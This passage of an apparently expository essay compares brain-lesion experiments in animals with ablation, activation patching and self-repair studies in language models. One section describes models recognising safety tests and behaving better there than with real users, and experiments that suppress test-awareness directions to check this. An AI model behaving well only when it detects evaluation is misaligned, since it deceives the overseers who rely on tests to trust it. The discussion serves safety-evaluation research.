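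That figure depends on whether the remaining vector, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, is rescaled. It is shorter than the original, which weakens the patch, so Makelov and colleagues rescale it to unit length. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss even larger, but the arithmetic gives an output of exactly 5. The same happens with the supposedly illusory direction $(1, 1, 0)$, since its remaining part points the same way. So after rescaling, the test doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves describe the distinction as artificial in the toy case, because rotating the hidden values swaps the roles of the directions. Settling the dispute therefore requires evidence from real models.

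Wu and colleagues object that patching the MLP direction in GPT-2 changed the name the model chose in at most 4.2% of cases. Comparable figures in their own work are often around 85%, so they read 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share such a signal, so a component matters if patching it removes about half of the logit difference, even if this rarely changes the answer by itself. This seems to justify their metric, but it doesn't settle which pathways the model normally uses. A more decisive test would need a network in which researchers had planted the pathways themselves.

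Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, start from the odd fact that one direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation that contains it. They prove that if an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole:

$$\text{effect(direction)} + \text{effect(rest)} \approx \text{effect(whole)}$$

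A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole layer only if the rest of the layer shifts the answer the opposite way. If the formula held exactly for the MLP layer in GPT-2, the rest would contribute −8 − 47, or −55%. In a normal run, the two parts change together and their effects largely cancel.

DAS tends to find such directions because its usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. On a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, patching one learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, which removed most of the excess across 14 models. They also found places in the network where patching a learned direction had an effect but patching the whole activation had no significant effect, so a researcher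 who relied on DAS alone would have located the information in the wrong place.

Wu and colleagues are right that these cancelling parts exist in the network, but if they cancel in normal use, they don't show that the layer normally passes the information on. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every learned direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. Patching even the residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues present as a success, has an effect 17 percentage points larger than patching the whole activation, so the size of its effect alone isn't evidence that it isolates the signal better.

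### Whether a measured effect carries over

Suppose patching one head changes the logit difference by 0.5. Researchers explaining the model often assume that the head would still contribute 0.5 if an earlier head changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one part at a time generally can't test this assumption. When a researcher patches the earlier head, the later one recomputes its output, so the experiment never combines a changed earlier head with an output the researcher has chosen for the later one.

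They propose running the missing combinations. Let $Y(u, v)$ be the logit difference when the earlier head outputs $u$ and the later head outputs $v$, with 0 standing for each head's normal output. The contrast is

$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 normally, 2.5 with only the later head changed and 2.0 with only the earlier head changed. If it is 1.5 with both changed, then $T = 1.5 - 2.0 - 2.5 + 3.0 = 0$, and the later head's effect is −0.5 whether or not the earlier head is changed. If it is 1.0 with both changed, then $T$ is −0.5, and the later head's effect doubles to −1.0 when the earlier head is changed.

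Kadu and colleagues measured how much changing one attention head in GPT-2 small alters the effect of a later one, using the heads that block the repeated name and the heads that copy the right one. In a typical run, changing an earlier head altered the later head's effect by 2.6% of its usual size. The largest change within a run was typically about 17%. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts also found small changes, but a planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive.

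This supports adding up the effects of these heads, but it doesn't rule out the problem seen in the songbird, where silencing Nif changed what HVC itself produced. Changing the earlier head in the model could likewise change what the later head outputs, and the test can't show this because it sets the later head's output directly.

### Where brains and models differ

Silencing Nif is most like zero ablation. It removed the steady drive HVC needed, just as zero ablation can remove a constant that later components rely on. Mean ablation and optimal ablation put a constant back. The equivalent in a bird would be to silence Nif and give HVC a steady current to compensate.

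Inserting false information is mainly a problem in models, because a researcher can replace an activation with one that means something else. Partial silencing could have a similar effect in a brain through the leftover activity that Slonina and colleagues warn about.

The largest difference is in how the effects change over time. HVC's background activity recovered over hours, and the song returned within two days. A model's weights stay fixed while it runs, so an ablation has the same effect on the thousandth prompt as on the first. Later components may compensate within a single run, but they don't gradually adapt to the missing part. A neuroscientist can therefore keep a region silent and wait to see whether the behavior recovers, as Quintana and colleagues did, while an interpretability researcher has to change the replacement value. Training the model further with the part ablated would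 let the remaining components adjust, but it would also let them learn the task again, which the finches and rats had no opportunity to do.

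## Losing a rule or losing ability in general

If a monkey should look away from a light but looks at it while part of its cortex is cooled, it may have lost the rule. It may also be seeing the light poorly, aiming its eyes badly or no longer interested in the juice reward. Premise 2 is that the loss concerns the rule and not general ability, and researchers usually test this with a second task. For example, *Acute Inactivation of Primary Auditory Cortex Causes a Sound Localisation Deficit* reports that ferrets became worse at locating sounds when their auditory cortex was cooled, and that the problem was specific to sound and not caused by a loss of motivation.

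A second task is less helpful for distinguishing the loss of a rule from a general loss of ability if it is easier than the first. Cooling the cingulate cortex clearly impaired only antisaccades, the harder of the two responses, but a mild general impairment could have produced the same result.

A double dissociation gives stronger evidence. This is when silencing part A impairs task 1 but spares task 2, and silencing part B does the reverse.

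### Cooling two auditory fields in cats

Stephen Lomber, who also worked on the monkey experiments, and Shveta Malhotra reported a well-known double dissociation in 2008. As Dolgin, in *Brain-freeze reveals auditory pathways*, describes, they placed cooling coils on the brains of three cats and silenced one auditory field at a time while the cats responded to sounds. The results were:

| Cooled | Locating a sound | Telling sound patterns apart |
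|---|---|---|
| Posterior auditory field | Severely impaired | Normal |
| Anterior auditory field | Normal | Severely impaired |

Each field serves as a control for the other. A cat whose posterior field was cooled could still tell patterns apart, so it could still hear, respond and pay attention. The surgery and the sensation of cold were also much the same for both fields.

Acoustics Today (2012) gives scores from a later experiment on four cats. The scores agreed with the 2008 results for locating sounds. A short burst of noise came from one of 13 speakers arranged in a semicircle, and the cat had to identify which one. Before and after cooling, the cats were right more than 80% of the time at every position. They did just as well while the anterior field was cooled. While the posterior field was cooled, they scored just above the 7.7% (1 in 13) expected from guessing. Cooling primary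 auditory cortex lowered accuracy to between 40% and 50%.

The same cats also judged whether a sound was moving left or right. As Acoustics Today reports, they again scored above 80% normally, fell to chance with the posterior field cold and were unaffected by cooling the anterior field. With primary auditory cortex cold they scored about 65%. That is a loss of about 15 points, compared with about 35 for locating a still sound, so the motion task might seem to depend less on this area. But a cat that guesses gets 50% on the motion task. The share of above-chance performance that survives is

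$$\frac{\text{cooled} - \text{chance}}{\text{normal} - \text{chance}}$$

If normal performance is 80% on both tasks, the cats kept (45 − 7.7) / (80 − 7.7), or about 0.52, of their above-chance performance for still sounds and (65 − 50) / (80 − 50), or 0.50, for moving ones. Cooling primary auditory cortex removed about half of their ability on each task, so these scores don't show a selective loss on either task.

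The 2008 result is convincing for the two tasks the cats performed, but it may not extend to everything "what" and "where" could mean. David Moore, a hearing researcher who wasn't involved, made this objection to Dolgin. The division is also less clear in ferrets. Slonina and colleagues report that losing the anterior or the posterior fields impaired sound localisation equally. Town and colleagues found that cooling a single region of auditory cortex impaired vowel discrimination in two ferrets and lowered the same animals' localisation accuracy by 14.8 and 12.9 percentage points. That region might do both jobs, or it might send signals to two later areas that each do one.

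### Why the harder task fails first

General damage often shows up first in the harder task. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, explains why this happens in small artificial neural networks that learn to pronounce written words. Training such a network on "dint" also improves its pronunciation of "tint", because both words need similar changes to the weights. Training it on "pint", an exception, makes its pronunciation of "tint" slightly worse. Regular words therefore reinforce one another. The network learns them faster and more accurately than exceptions, and it can take more damage before it loses them.

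A brain-damaged patient known as KT showed a similar pattern, reading every regular word and made-up word correctly but only 47% of irregular words. Partial damage to a single reading system could produce this pattern, so it does not show that KT had lost a separate store of irregular words.

A toy example with invented scores shows how this can mislead. Suppose that two tasks rely on the same group of neurons, but in different ways:

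| Neurons still working | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 95% |
| 60% | 90% | 65% |
| 20% | 30% | 50% |

An animal with 60% of the neurons left seems to have lost only task 2. An animal with 20% left does worse on task 1 than on task 2. Together, the two results look like a double dissociation, although the animals have lost different amounts of the same resource. Neuropsychologists call this a resource artefact.

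The warning sign is that the first animal beats the second on *both* tasks. Let $f_1(r)$ and $f_2(r)$ be accuracy on the two tasks when an amount $r$ of the shared resource remains, and assume that having more of it never hurts. Then for animals A and B,

$$f_1(r_A) > f_1(r_B) \;\Rightarrow\; r_A > r_B \;\Rightarrow\; f_2(r_A) \ge f_2(r_B)$$

A single resource therefore can't make A better than B at task 1 and B better than A at task 2. The cats located sounds better with the anterior field cold than with the posterior field cold, but told patterns apart better with the posterior field cold. Different degrees of a general loss, whether of hearing or of motivation, can't explain this crossover.

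When researchers have silenced only one part, they have to control for task difficulty in other ways. They can compare two tasks that the animal normally performs equally well, but it's better to match them at a lower level of accuracy, because scores near 100% hide differences in how fragile the tasks are. Both tasks in the table start at 95%, yet one is far more fragile.

Experimenters can also vary the amount of damage, for example by changing the temperature of a cooling loop. If performance on one task falls to chance while performance on the other stays normal, a difference in difficulty is a poor explanation for the loss. If performance on the second task starts to fall soon after the first, the tasks may both depend on the same resource, or the cold may have reached a neighbouring area.

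Researchers could follow up the cingulate result with a second task that is as hard as an antisaccade but requires no "away" rule. They could dim the light until monkeys made as many errors looking towards it as they normally make looking away. If cooling impaired antisaccades but not this task, difficulty would be a less likely explanation for the antisaccade errors. If it impaired both, the cingulate cortex might provide effort or attention for any hard task. The match would still be imperfect, because the difficulty would come from seeing the light rather than from controlling the eye movement.

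### A double dissociation without separate modules

Another patient, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. The cases of KT and WB together seemed to show that the brain has one module for known words and another for the regularities of spelling. Mancini and Magnuson note that researchers long treated such double dissociations as the gold standard for establishing modules.

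Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, gave a counterexample, which *Commentary on Thomas* explains. Plaut trained a network to get from a word's spelling to its meaning. Some of its connections ran forward from spelling to meaning, and others were recurrent, feeding activity back into the network. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so they made better use of the recurrent connections and depended less on the forward ones. Damaging the forward connections mainly impaired abstract words, and damaging the recurrent ones mainly impaired concrete words. The network processed both kinds of word with the same connections, although the usual reasoning from this pattern of damage would conclude that each kind had its own module.

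Still, the double dissociation did show that the network's two sets of connections do different work, and that the two kinds of word depend on them to different degrees. The mistake is to name each set after the words it affects most. Bullinaria likewise sees the disagreement with Plaut as mostly about terminology. By the same reasoning, a double dissociation between two task rules would show that the rules depend on two parts to different degrees, but not that each part contains one of the rules.

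The single-route network in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* also produced apparent double dissociations, which the paper attributes to the tails of a bell curve. Random damage will hurt one ability more in some copies of a network and the other ability more in others. A researcher who searches through many patients and reports the two most striking cases could likewise be picking out the extremes of random variation.

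This is less of a problem for the cooling experiments, because the researchers chose the sites in advance and could silence different fields in the same animal. In the later experiment, cooling the posterior field impaired all four cats. Chater argues that double dissociation isn't reliable as an abstract principle, and that researchers should judge each case on its merits, together with other evidence. That seems right, and by that standard repeated experiments with chosen sites are considerably better evidence than a pair of unusual patients.

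### Random and damage-matched controls

Ablating an equal number of random parts, as Yin and Steinhardt did with attention heads, shows whether removing any set of parts that size would have caused the loss. It doesn't show that the loss is specific to the rule, because the targeted parts may matter more for everything the model does.

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*. They measured how well the activations of six models, with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters, predicted brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. They then identified a core of weights important for all three languages and set the top 1% to zero. The correlation between predicted and actual brain activity fell by 60% on average.

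But the lesion also severely damaged the models' basic ability to predict text. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Guessing evenly among all of this model's roughly 150,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 150,000, so the lesioned model did much worse than even guessing. A model this damaged would probably do worse on almost any test.

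Cui and colleagues also ablated random weights, and they point out that the losses were concentrated in the brain's language areas. They accept that neither the random ablation nor the location of the losses fully rules out general damage. They suggest varying the size of the lesion and comparing it with other lesions that harm language modelling equally.

To illustrate that second comparison with invented numbers, suppose ablating 20 chosen heads lowers accuracy on a rule from 90% to 40% and raises perplexity on ordinary text from 10 to 14. Ablating 20 random heads changes neither by much. The researcher then ablates more random heads until perplexity also reaches 14. If accuracy on the rule is still 85%, general damage of this kind explains only about 5 of the 50 points lost. If accuracy has dropped to 45%, it could explain nearly all of them. However, two ablations can raise perplexity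 equally while one of them does more harm to something the task needs, such as using the examples in a prompt.

Cui and colleagues' lesions of weights important for one language are more informative, because general damage wouldn't easily produce the same pattern of effects. The models still worked overall, but the prediction of brain activity weakened most for native speakers of the matching language. The English lesion also weakened prediction more for French speakers than for Chinese speakers, and the French lesion weakened it more for English speakers than for Chinese speakers.

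### Language symptoms after different lesions

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) compared damage to attention with damage to MLP layers. They zeroed 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weights in one matrix of one layer in each of five models with about a billion parameters. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked the damaged models' writing for 21 symptoms of aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage.

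The two kinds of lesion did similar amounts of damage overall, with at least one symptom appearing in 56.8% of responses after attention lesions and 59.4% after MLP lesions. But MLP lesions shifted the text towards unclear meaning, stock phrases and wandering off topic, while attention lesions caused disproportionately more problems such as false starts and sound-based word errors. This difference remained when the team matched lesions by total number of symptoms or by output length.

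So MLP lesions aren't just larger attention lesions, but the difference is small. Across all symptoms, the distance between the two profiles was 3.7 percentage points, or 8.1 when the team zeroed the whole matrix. Both kinds of lesion mostly caused the same symptoms, so this is far from the clean double dissociation in cats. Roll and colleagues also acknowledge that their controls don't impair the model exactly as much as the lesions do.

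### Neurons for different kinds of reasoning

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found much larger differences. They tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in four domains: language (such as matching a verb to its subject), formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning (such as whether an object floats) and social reasoning (such as how someone feels after losing a competition). Each problem had two versions with different right answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.

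For each task, the team used attribution patching to find the 0.1% of MLP neurons that contributed most to the right answer. They then ran the model on a *different* task and replaced those neurons' activations with the values they took on the other version of that second task's problem. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points if the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 if they didn't. By domain, the losses in percentage points were:

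| Domain | Its neurons, on its other tasks | Its neurons, on other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons, on its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Silencing other domains' neurons lowered accuracy on formal reasoning by only 1.9 points (last column). It would probably have dropped more if formal reasoning were fragile. The four domains were also similarly difficult before silencing, with average accuracies between 81% and 85%. For social reasoning, the differences were not statistically significant.

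This comparison is better than one with random neurons, which might do little in any task, because every set here came from neurons that matter for some task. The team also varied the number of neurons ablated in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. With the top 0.05% ablated, tasks in the same domain lost 13 times as much accuracy as tasks in other domains. With the top 5% ablated, they lost 2.6 times as much (43.0 points against 16.6), so the damage was more general when more neurons were ablated.

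The size of the effect depends heavily on the replacement values. In the same model, replacing the values of formal-reasoning neurons with those from the other version of the problem lowered accuracy within their domain by 32.9 points, but replacing them with average values lowered it by only 8.0. Values from the other version actively push the model towards a wrong answer. The pattern across domains held with both kinds of replacement values.

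Attribution patching can also miss general machinery, because it gives a score of zero to any neuron with the same activation in both versions of a problem, even if the model needs that neuron. The experiment therefore shows that largely separate neurons carry the information that decides the answer in different domains, but not how much enabling machinery the domains share. A domain is also much broader than a rule. To show that some neurons matter for one particular rule, researchers would have to show that silencing them impairs that rule but spares an equally difficult one that uses the same words.

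### Suppressing a model's representation of being tested

Random controls are also useful in AI safety. A model that can recognise a safety test may behave better in it than it would with real users. Developers can look for directions in the model's activations that distinguish tests from ordinary use, suppress them, and see whether it misbehaves more often. As a control, they can intervene on random directions instead. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes an experiment of this kind.

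If misbehaviour rises when developers suppress the chosen directions but not when they disturb the activations equally along random ones, the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the rise. But a random direction may have little influence on anything the model does, so disturbing it by the same amount may do less damage. The chosen directions may also represent more than being tested. Safety tests often involve ethical dilemmas and suspicious requests, so a direction that distinguishes them from ordinary prompts could partly represent caution. Suppressing it might then make the model less careful, whether or not the model had recognised the test.

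A stricter control would suppress directions for other meaningful concepts, chosen so that suppressing them lowers the model's scores on ordinary tasks as much as suppressing the original directions does. Developers could also suppress the original directions in realistic situations that the model doesn't believe are tests. If misbehaviour rose there too, the directions would have to affect more than test recognition.

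## Backups and compensation

The argument from a lost behaviour to a location assumes (premise 3) that no other part can take over from the silenced one. When silencing a part doesn't change the behaviour, the interpretation therefore depends on how well and how quickly the rest of the system can compensate.

### Two routes to an eye movement

The areas that launch saccades are a classic example. The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus both connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes, and electrically stimulating either area quickly produces a saccade. *Saccade-related activity in the prefrontal cortex* describes experiments in which Schiller and colleagues destroyed the frontal eye field in monkeys. For a time the monkeys neglected the opposite side of the visual field and made fewer saccades towards it, but they recovered. Monkeys that lost both areas could no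 longer make saccades to visual targets and improved little with time.

Losing only the colliculus also did little lasting harm. Wurtz (2015), in *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision*, recalls that lesions there mainly delayed saccades and made their size more variable for a while. This was surprising because the colliculus contains neurons that fire before saccades and form an orderly map of their directions and sizes. The lesion results fit the OR arrangement, in which either part is enough. Bell and Bultitude explain that the results suggested two overlapping but independent pathways.

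Muscimol revealed a larger role for the colliculus than lesions had. Hikosaka and Wurtz injected the drug there and tested monkeys about an hour later, whereas monkeys with lesions had been tested days later. Saccades started late, as they had after lesions, but they were also much slower and had the wrong size and direction, especially when the monkey had to remember the target. After large injections on both sides, monkeys couldn't make any saccades to visual targets, according to *Dynamic control of eye-head gaze shifts by a spiking neural network model*. The frontal eye field evidently can't take over from the colliculus immediately.

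In a more direct test, researchers silenced the colliculus with the anaesthetic lidocaine and then stimulated the frontal eye field. The stimulation failed to produce a saccade in about half of cases, and in the rest, the eyes' landing positions varied abnormally. If the pathways were independent, the stimulation should have worked as usual. Bell and Bultitude conclude that one structure can compensate for the loss of the other, but only after a delay in which the brain reorganises.

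Lidocaine also blocks axons that pass through the tissue, so some of the failures might come from interrupted communication between the frontal eye field and the brainstem. Muscimol probably avoids this problem, but part of its sudden effect could come from disturbing the brainstem, much as silencing Nif in a finch disturbed HVC. The double lesion shows that a recovered monkey depends on whichever structure it has left, but not what each structure contributed before the damage.

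Mohler and Wurtz found a similar backup for vision. Removing part of primary visual cortex left monkeys unable to detect flashed spots in part of the visual field, but they recovered within about a month. Damaging the colliculus alone did not impair detection. Monkeys with both kinds of damage stayed blind where the affected parts of the visual field overlapped for the rest of the experiment (4 to 15 weeks). They could still see where only one lesion affected the visual field, so general damage can't explain the blindness.

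More damage doesn't always cause a larger deficit. A cat that loses visual cortex on one side turns less towards objects in the opposite half of its visual field, but removing the colliculus on the other side of the brain restores the response. This is the Sprague effect, and it resembles Hussein's finding that prosaccades returned to normal when area 9/46d was cooled as well as area 46.

### Two hemispheres and one plan

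A backup can also work within a single trial. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, used light to silence premotor cortex in mice that were preparing a movement. The activity that specified the coming movement quickly returned after they silenced one hemisphere, but not after they silenced both. They also cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the hemispheres, and found that each hemisphere could maintain the plan alone. So the intact hemisphere must have supplied the information that restored the silenced one.

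In *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks* (2021), Chen, Kang and colleagues recorded from both hemispheres of mice at once. The mice felt a pole with their whiskers, waited 1.7 seconds, then licked left or right depending on where the pole had been. When the researchers briefly silenced one hemisphere during the wait, accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 77.3%. By the end of the wait, the difference in firing between left and right trials had recovered to 2.24 spikes per second, compared with 2.87 normally.

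The mice behind these averages differed widely. In some, each hemisphere kept the plan while the other was silenced, and recovery was strong. In others, silencing the left hemisphere also erased the plan from the right, and neither recovered it. The left hemisphere led in this way when the mice used their right whiskers. When the team trained other mice with the pole on the left, the right hemisphere tended to lead.

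Normally both hemispheres carry the plan, and a decoder can predict the mouse's choice from either. In some of these mice, though, silencing one hemisphere also disrupted the plan in the other, so the second copy could not serve as a backup. With recordings alone, we would have concluded that every mouse had one.

The effect of silencing can also fade over days. Sato reports in *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex* that silencing one side of a motor area impaired eye movements to the opposite side on the first day, but much less after several days of repetition. Silencing both sides abolished the recovered movements. A researcher who began testing in the second week might have concluded that the area had no role.

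### Why silencing LIP seemed to do nothing

Katz and colleagues found no effect of silencing the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) on judgements of motion, and their experiment had unusually strong controls. Two monkeys watched a moving pattern for about a second, then looked at one of two targets to report its direction. The team compared LIP with the middle temporal area (MT), which represents visual motion. They measured how well a neuron's firing predicted the monkey's choice when the stimulus was the same. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, LIP neurons averaged 0.70 and MT neurons 0.54.

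The team then injected muscimol into each area, with electrodes 1 mm away to confirm that the neurons fell silent. The measure of sensitivity is how steeply the monkey's choices change with the strength of the motion:

| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with muscimol | 6 | 21 |
| Change in sensitivity | −68.5% (p = 0.002) | −3.7% (p = 0.16) |

The LIP figures are consistent with a true loss of roughly 9%, but not with one close to the loss in MT. The large effect in MT shows that the task could reveal a deficit. Silencing LIP also reduced free choices of the opposite side by 8.9% on average, so the drug had reached neurons that affect behaviour.

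Katz and colleagues also looked for compensation and found no sign of it within or across sessions. In six further sessions, they put both targets on the side of the visual field that the silenced LIP represents, so that the other hemisphere could help less, and saw no clear change. They accepted that other areas might still compensate very quickly.

Jeurissen and colleagues report a different result in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (2022). They first mapped the LIP neurons in one hemisphere that stay active while a monkey plans a saccade. These neurons covered a region 6 to 10 mm long and 3 to 7 mm deep, so the team made several muscimol injections in each of three monkeys. They used chemogenetics in a fourth. They estimate that they silenced about 1.5 times as much cortex as Katz and colleagues had.

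Two of the monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two flashed targets had appeared first. In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four chose the side opposite the silenced LIP less often than before. In the sessions with a clear initial bias, they were right on only about 60% of trials when the correct target was on that side, and on 80–100% when it was on the other. The bias then faded and was almost gone by trial 500. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it was also weaker in later sessions.

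Recordings showed that the neurons stayed silent throughout, so the drug had not worn off. At the end of some sessions, the team offered two of the monkeys a treat on each side. Both still strongly preferred the treat on the unaffected side, so they had compensated in the trained task but not in general.

Averaging over a session can easily hide such an effect. Suppose a bias of 20 percentage points fades steadily to zero over 500 trials. It averages 18 points over the first 100 trials but only 5 over a session of 1,000. Averaging can't fully explain the earlier null result, though, because Katz and colleagues looked for changes within sessions. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the smaller injections left enough of LIP working for the monkeys to compensate faster. They also suggest that the motion in the earlier task was so conspicuous that the monkeys may not have needed to add up evidence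 over time.

The new result shows that LIP influences decisions, but it doesn't restore the claim that LIP adds up the evidence. Silencing it mainly biased the monkeys against one side, and the effects on sensitivity were inconsistent. A monkey that undervalues targets on one side would show the same bias even if another area adds up the evidence. The LIP in the other hemisphere was still working, so silencing both would be a stronger test.

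Nobody knows which areas compensated. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes a scanning study in which several frontal, parietal and temporal areas became more active when monkeys chose the affected side even though LIP was silenced. These areas are good candidates, but their activity is only correlated with those choices. To show that one of them compensates, researchers would have to silence it together with LIP.

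The same problem may affect the experiments on rules. Ma and colleagues found that monkeys still switched rules promptly while their cingulate cortex was cooled, but an effect that disappeared within the first few blocks of trials would have been easy to miss.

### Self-repair in language models

When part of a language model is ablated, later components can change their contribution within the same run and partly preserve the model's behaviour. This is called self-repair. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 small, where backup heads copy the right name when the name mover heads are ablated. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described the same kind of response and called it the Hydra effect.

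*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the intact model favours the right name by 2.57 logits in the Mary and John task. Ablating the three main name movers, the heads that write the answer, changes this by only 0.28, or 11%. Ablating them together with eight known backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. If the heads worked independently, the ratio would be about 1. The first ablation alone would make the name movers seem almost unimportant.

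The backups are hard to find because they may do very little until something else fails. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads already removed. Let $z_0$ be the model's normal logits and $z_M$ its logits with a set of components $M$ ablated. If $S$ is the set of main heads and $u$ is a candidate, the effects of ablating $u$ in the two conditions are

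$$\delta_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}$$

and the conditional co-ablation score is

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the average squared size of the change, weighted towards tokens to which the intact model assigns high probability. The score is zero for a head that matters equally in both conditions and positive for a head that matters more once the main heads are gone.

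### Why a dormant backup looks irrelevant

Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. A toy network shows how. Its output is the sum of a main part $p$, a backup $b$ and an irrelevant part $n$:

$$y = p + b + n, \qquad b = \max(0,\; 1 - 2p), \qquad n = 0$$

Normally $p = 1$, so $b = 0$. The irrelevant part, $n$, is also 0. A small change in $b$ would alter the output as much as the same change in $n$, and ablating either has no effect. Any score calculated from these measurements will therefore be the same for $b$ and $n$. Once we remove $p$, $b$ rises to 1 and keeps the output at 1. Ablating $b$ then lowers the output to 0, while ablating $n$ still has no effect.

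The proof concerns measurements of one component at a time, so a researcher might still notice the backup by reading the weights that connect it to the main part.

With this score, there is also no need to test every combination of heads. A candidate can interact with each of the three main heads, with each pair of them and with all three together, for a total of seven interactions. Ablating all three main heads changes the candidate's effect by the sum of these interactions, so one additional ablation is enough to measure that sum.

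In GPT-2 small, a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Guessing would give 50%. But 133 of the 141 candidates aren't known backups, so even a good ranking puts some other heads near the top. The list of known backups also came from earlier experiments that removed the same three heads, so the ranking agrees with it partly because both rely on the same removals.

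The controls are more persuasive. The team searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth, in the damage their removal caused and in how far it moved the output. Removing these sets exposed the backups no better than guessing (40%). The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to any disturbance of that size. When the team removed the main heads but froze the highest-ranked candidate backups at their normal outputs, the model's preference for the right name fell sharply, which shows that the change in these heads was preserving the answer.

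### Compensators that were already working

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts already oppose the main signal in the intact model, rather than switching on after ablation. In their account, ablating the main part removes the signal these parts were opposing, so their opposition disappears and the answer partly survives.

The team tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judged statements true or false, and each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons (the core) carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers then varied the core's signal gradually. If a core neuron has activation $a$ on the statement and $a'$ on its partner, they set it to

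$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}$$

The dose $\lambda$ is 1 in the normal model. At 0 the neuron has the same value for both statements, and at −1 it has its normal value for the partner statement.

Zero ablation can fail to remove a neuron's signal. In an invented example, the neuron's activation is 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false partner. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which pushes the model strongly towards "false", and a dose of +2 on the false statement, which strengthens the right answer.

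At each dose, the team measured how much a later direction $r$ contributed to the right verdict, and found that the contribution followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

The term $\text{own}_r$ is the contribution that doesn't depend on the core. The slope $\gamma_r$ is negative for a counterweight, which opposes the core, and positive for a part that passes the core's signal on.

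Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The team fitted each line to doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at ½ and −½, where the typical prediction error was 9% of the direction's full range. Slopes tended to be steeper for directions that the weights connected more strongly to the core. On the Mary and John task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

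The large share of counterweights may not be typical, because the team chose directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. The response also levels off beyond a dose of −1 instead of following the straight line. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that some other smooth curve might fit the doses in between.

### Telling recruitment from release

Deleting the main part gives only a before and an after, which can't separate the two accounts. The invented contributions below all rise by the same amount when the signal disappears:

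| | Normal signal (λ = 1) | Half signal (λ = ½) | No signal (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup that switches on below ½ | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Counterweight with no contribution of its own | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Counterweight that also contributes 1.0 of its own | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The bottom row complicates the dispute, because a counterweight can look dormant in the intact model when its own contribution happens to cancel its opposition. A head can therefore have no effect before the ablation and a large one afterwards without having switched on.

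The conditional co-ablation score would be positive for the top and bottom rows, but negative for the middle row, where the effect shrinks. So the heads that Gong and colleagues found are probably not just releasing the answer from opposition. They could still be counterweights of the kind in the bottom row. (The comparison is rough, because the two teams measure contributions differently.)

Measuring the known backup heads at many doses between 1 and 0 would show whether they switch on or act as counterweights. A backup that switches on should stay flat and then rise, while a counterweight should change steadily from the start. The half-dose results already favour steady change for most of the directions in the true/false task, but they don't exclude a switch in components that the team didn't select or that didn't follow the law.

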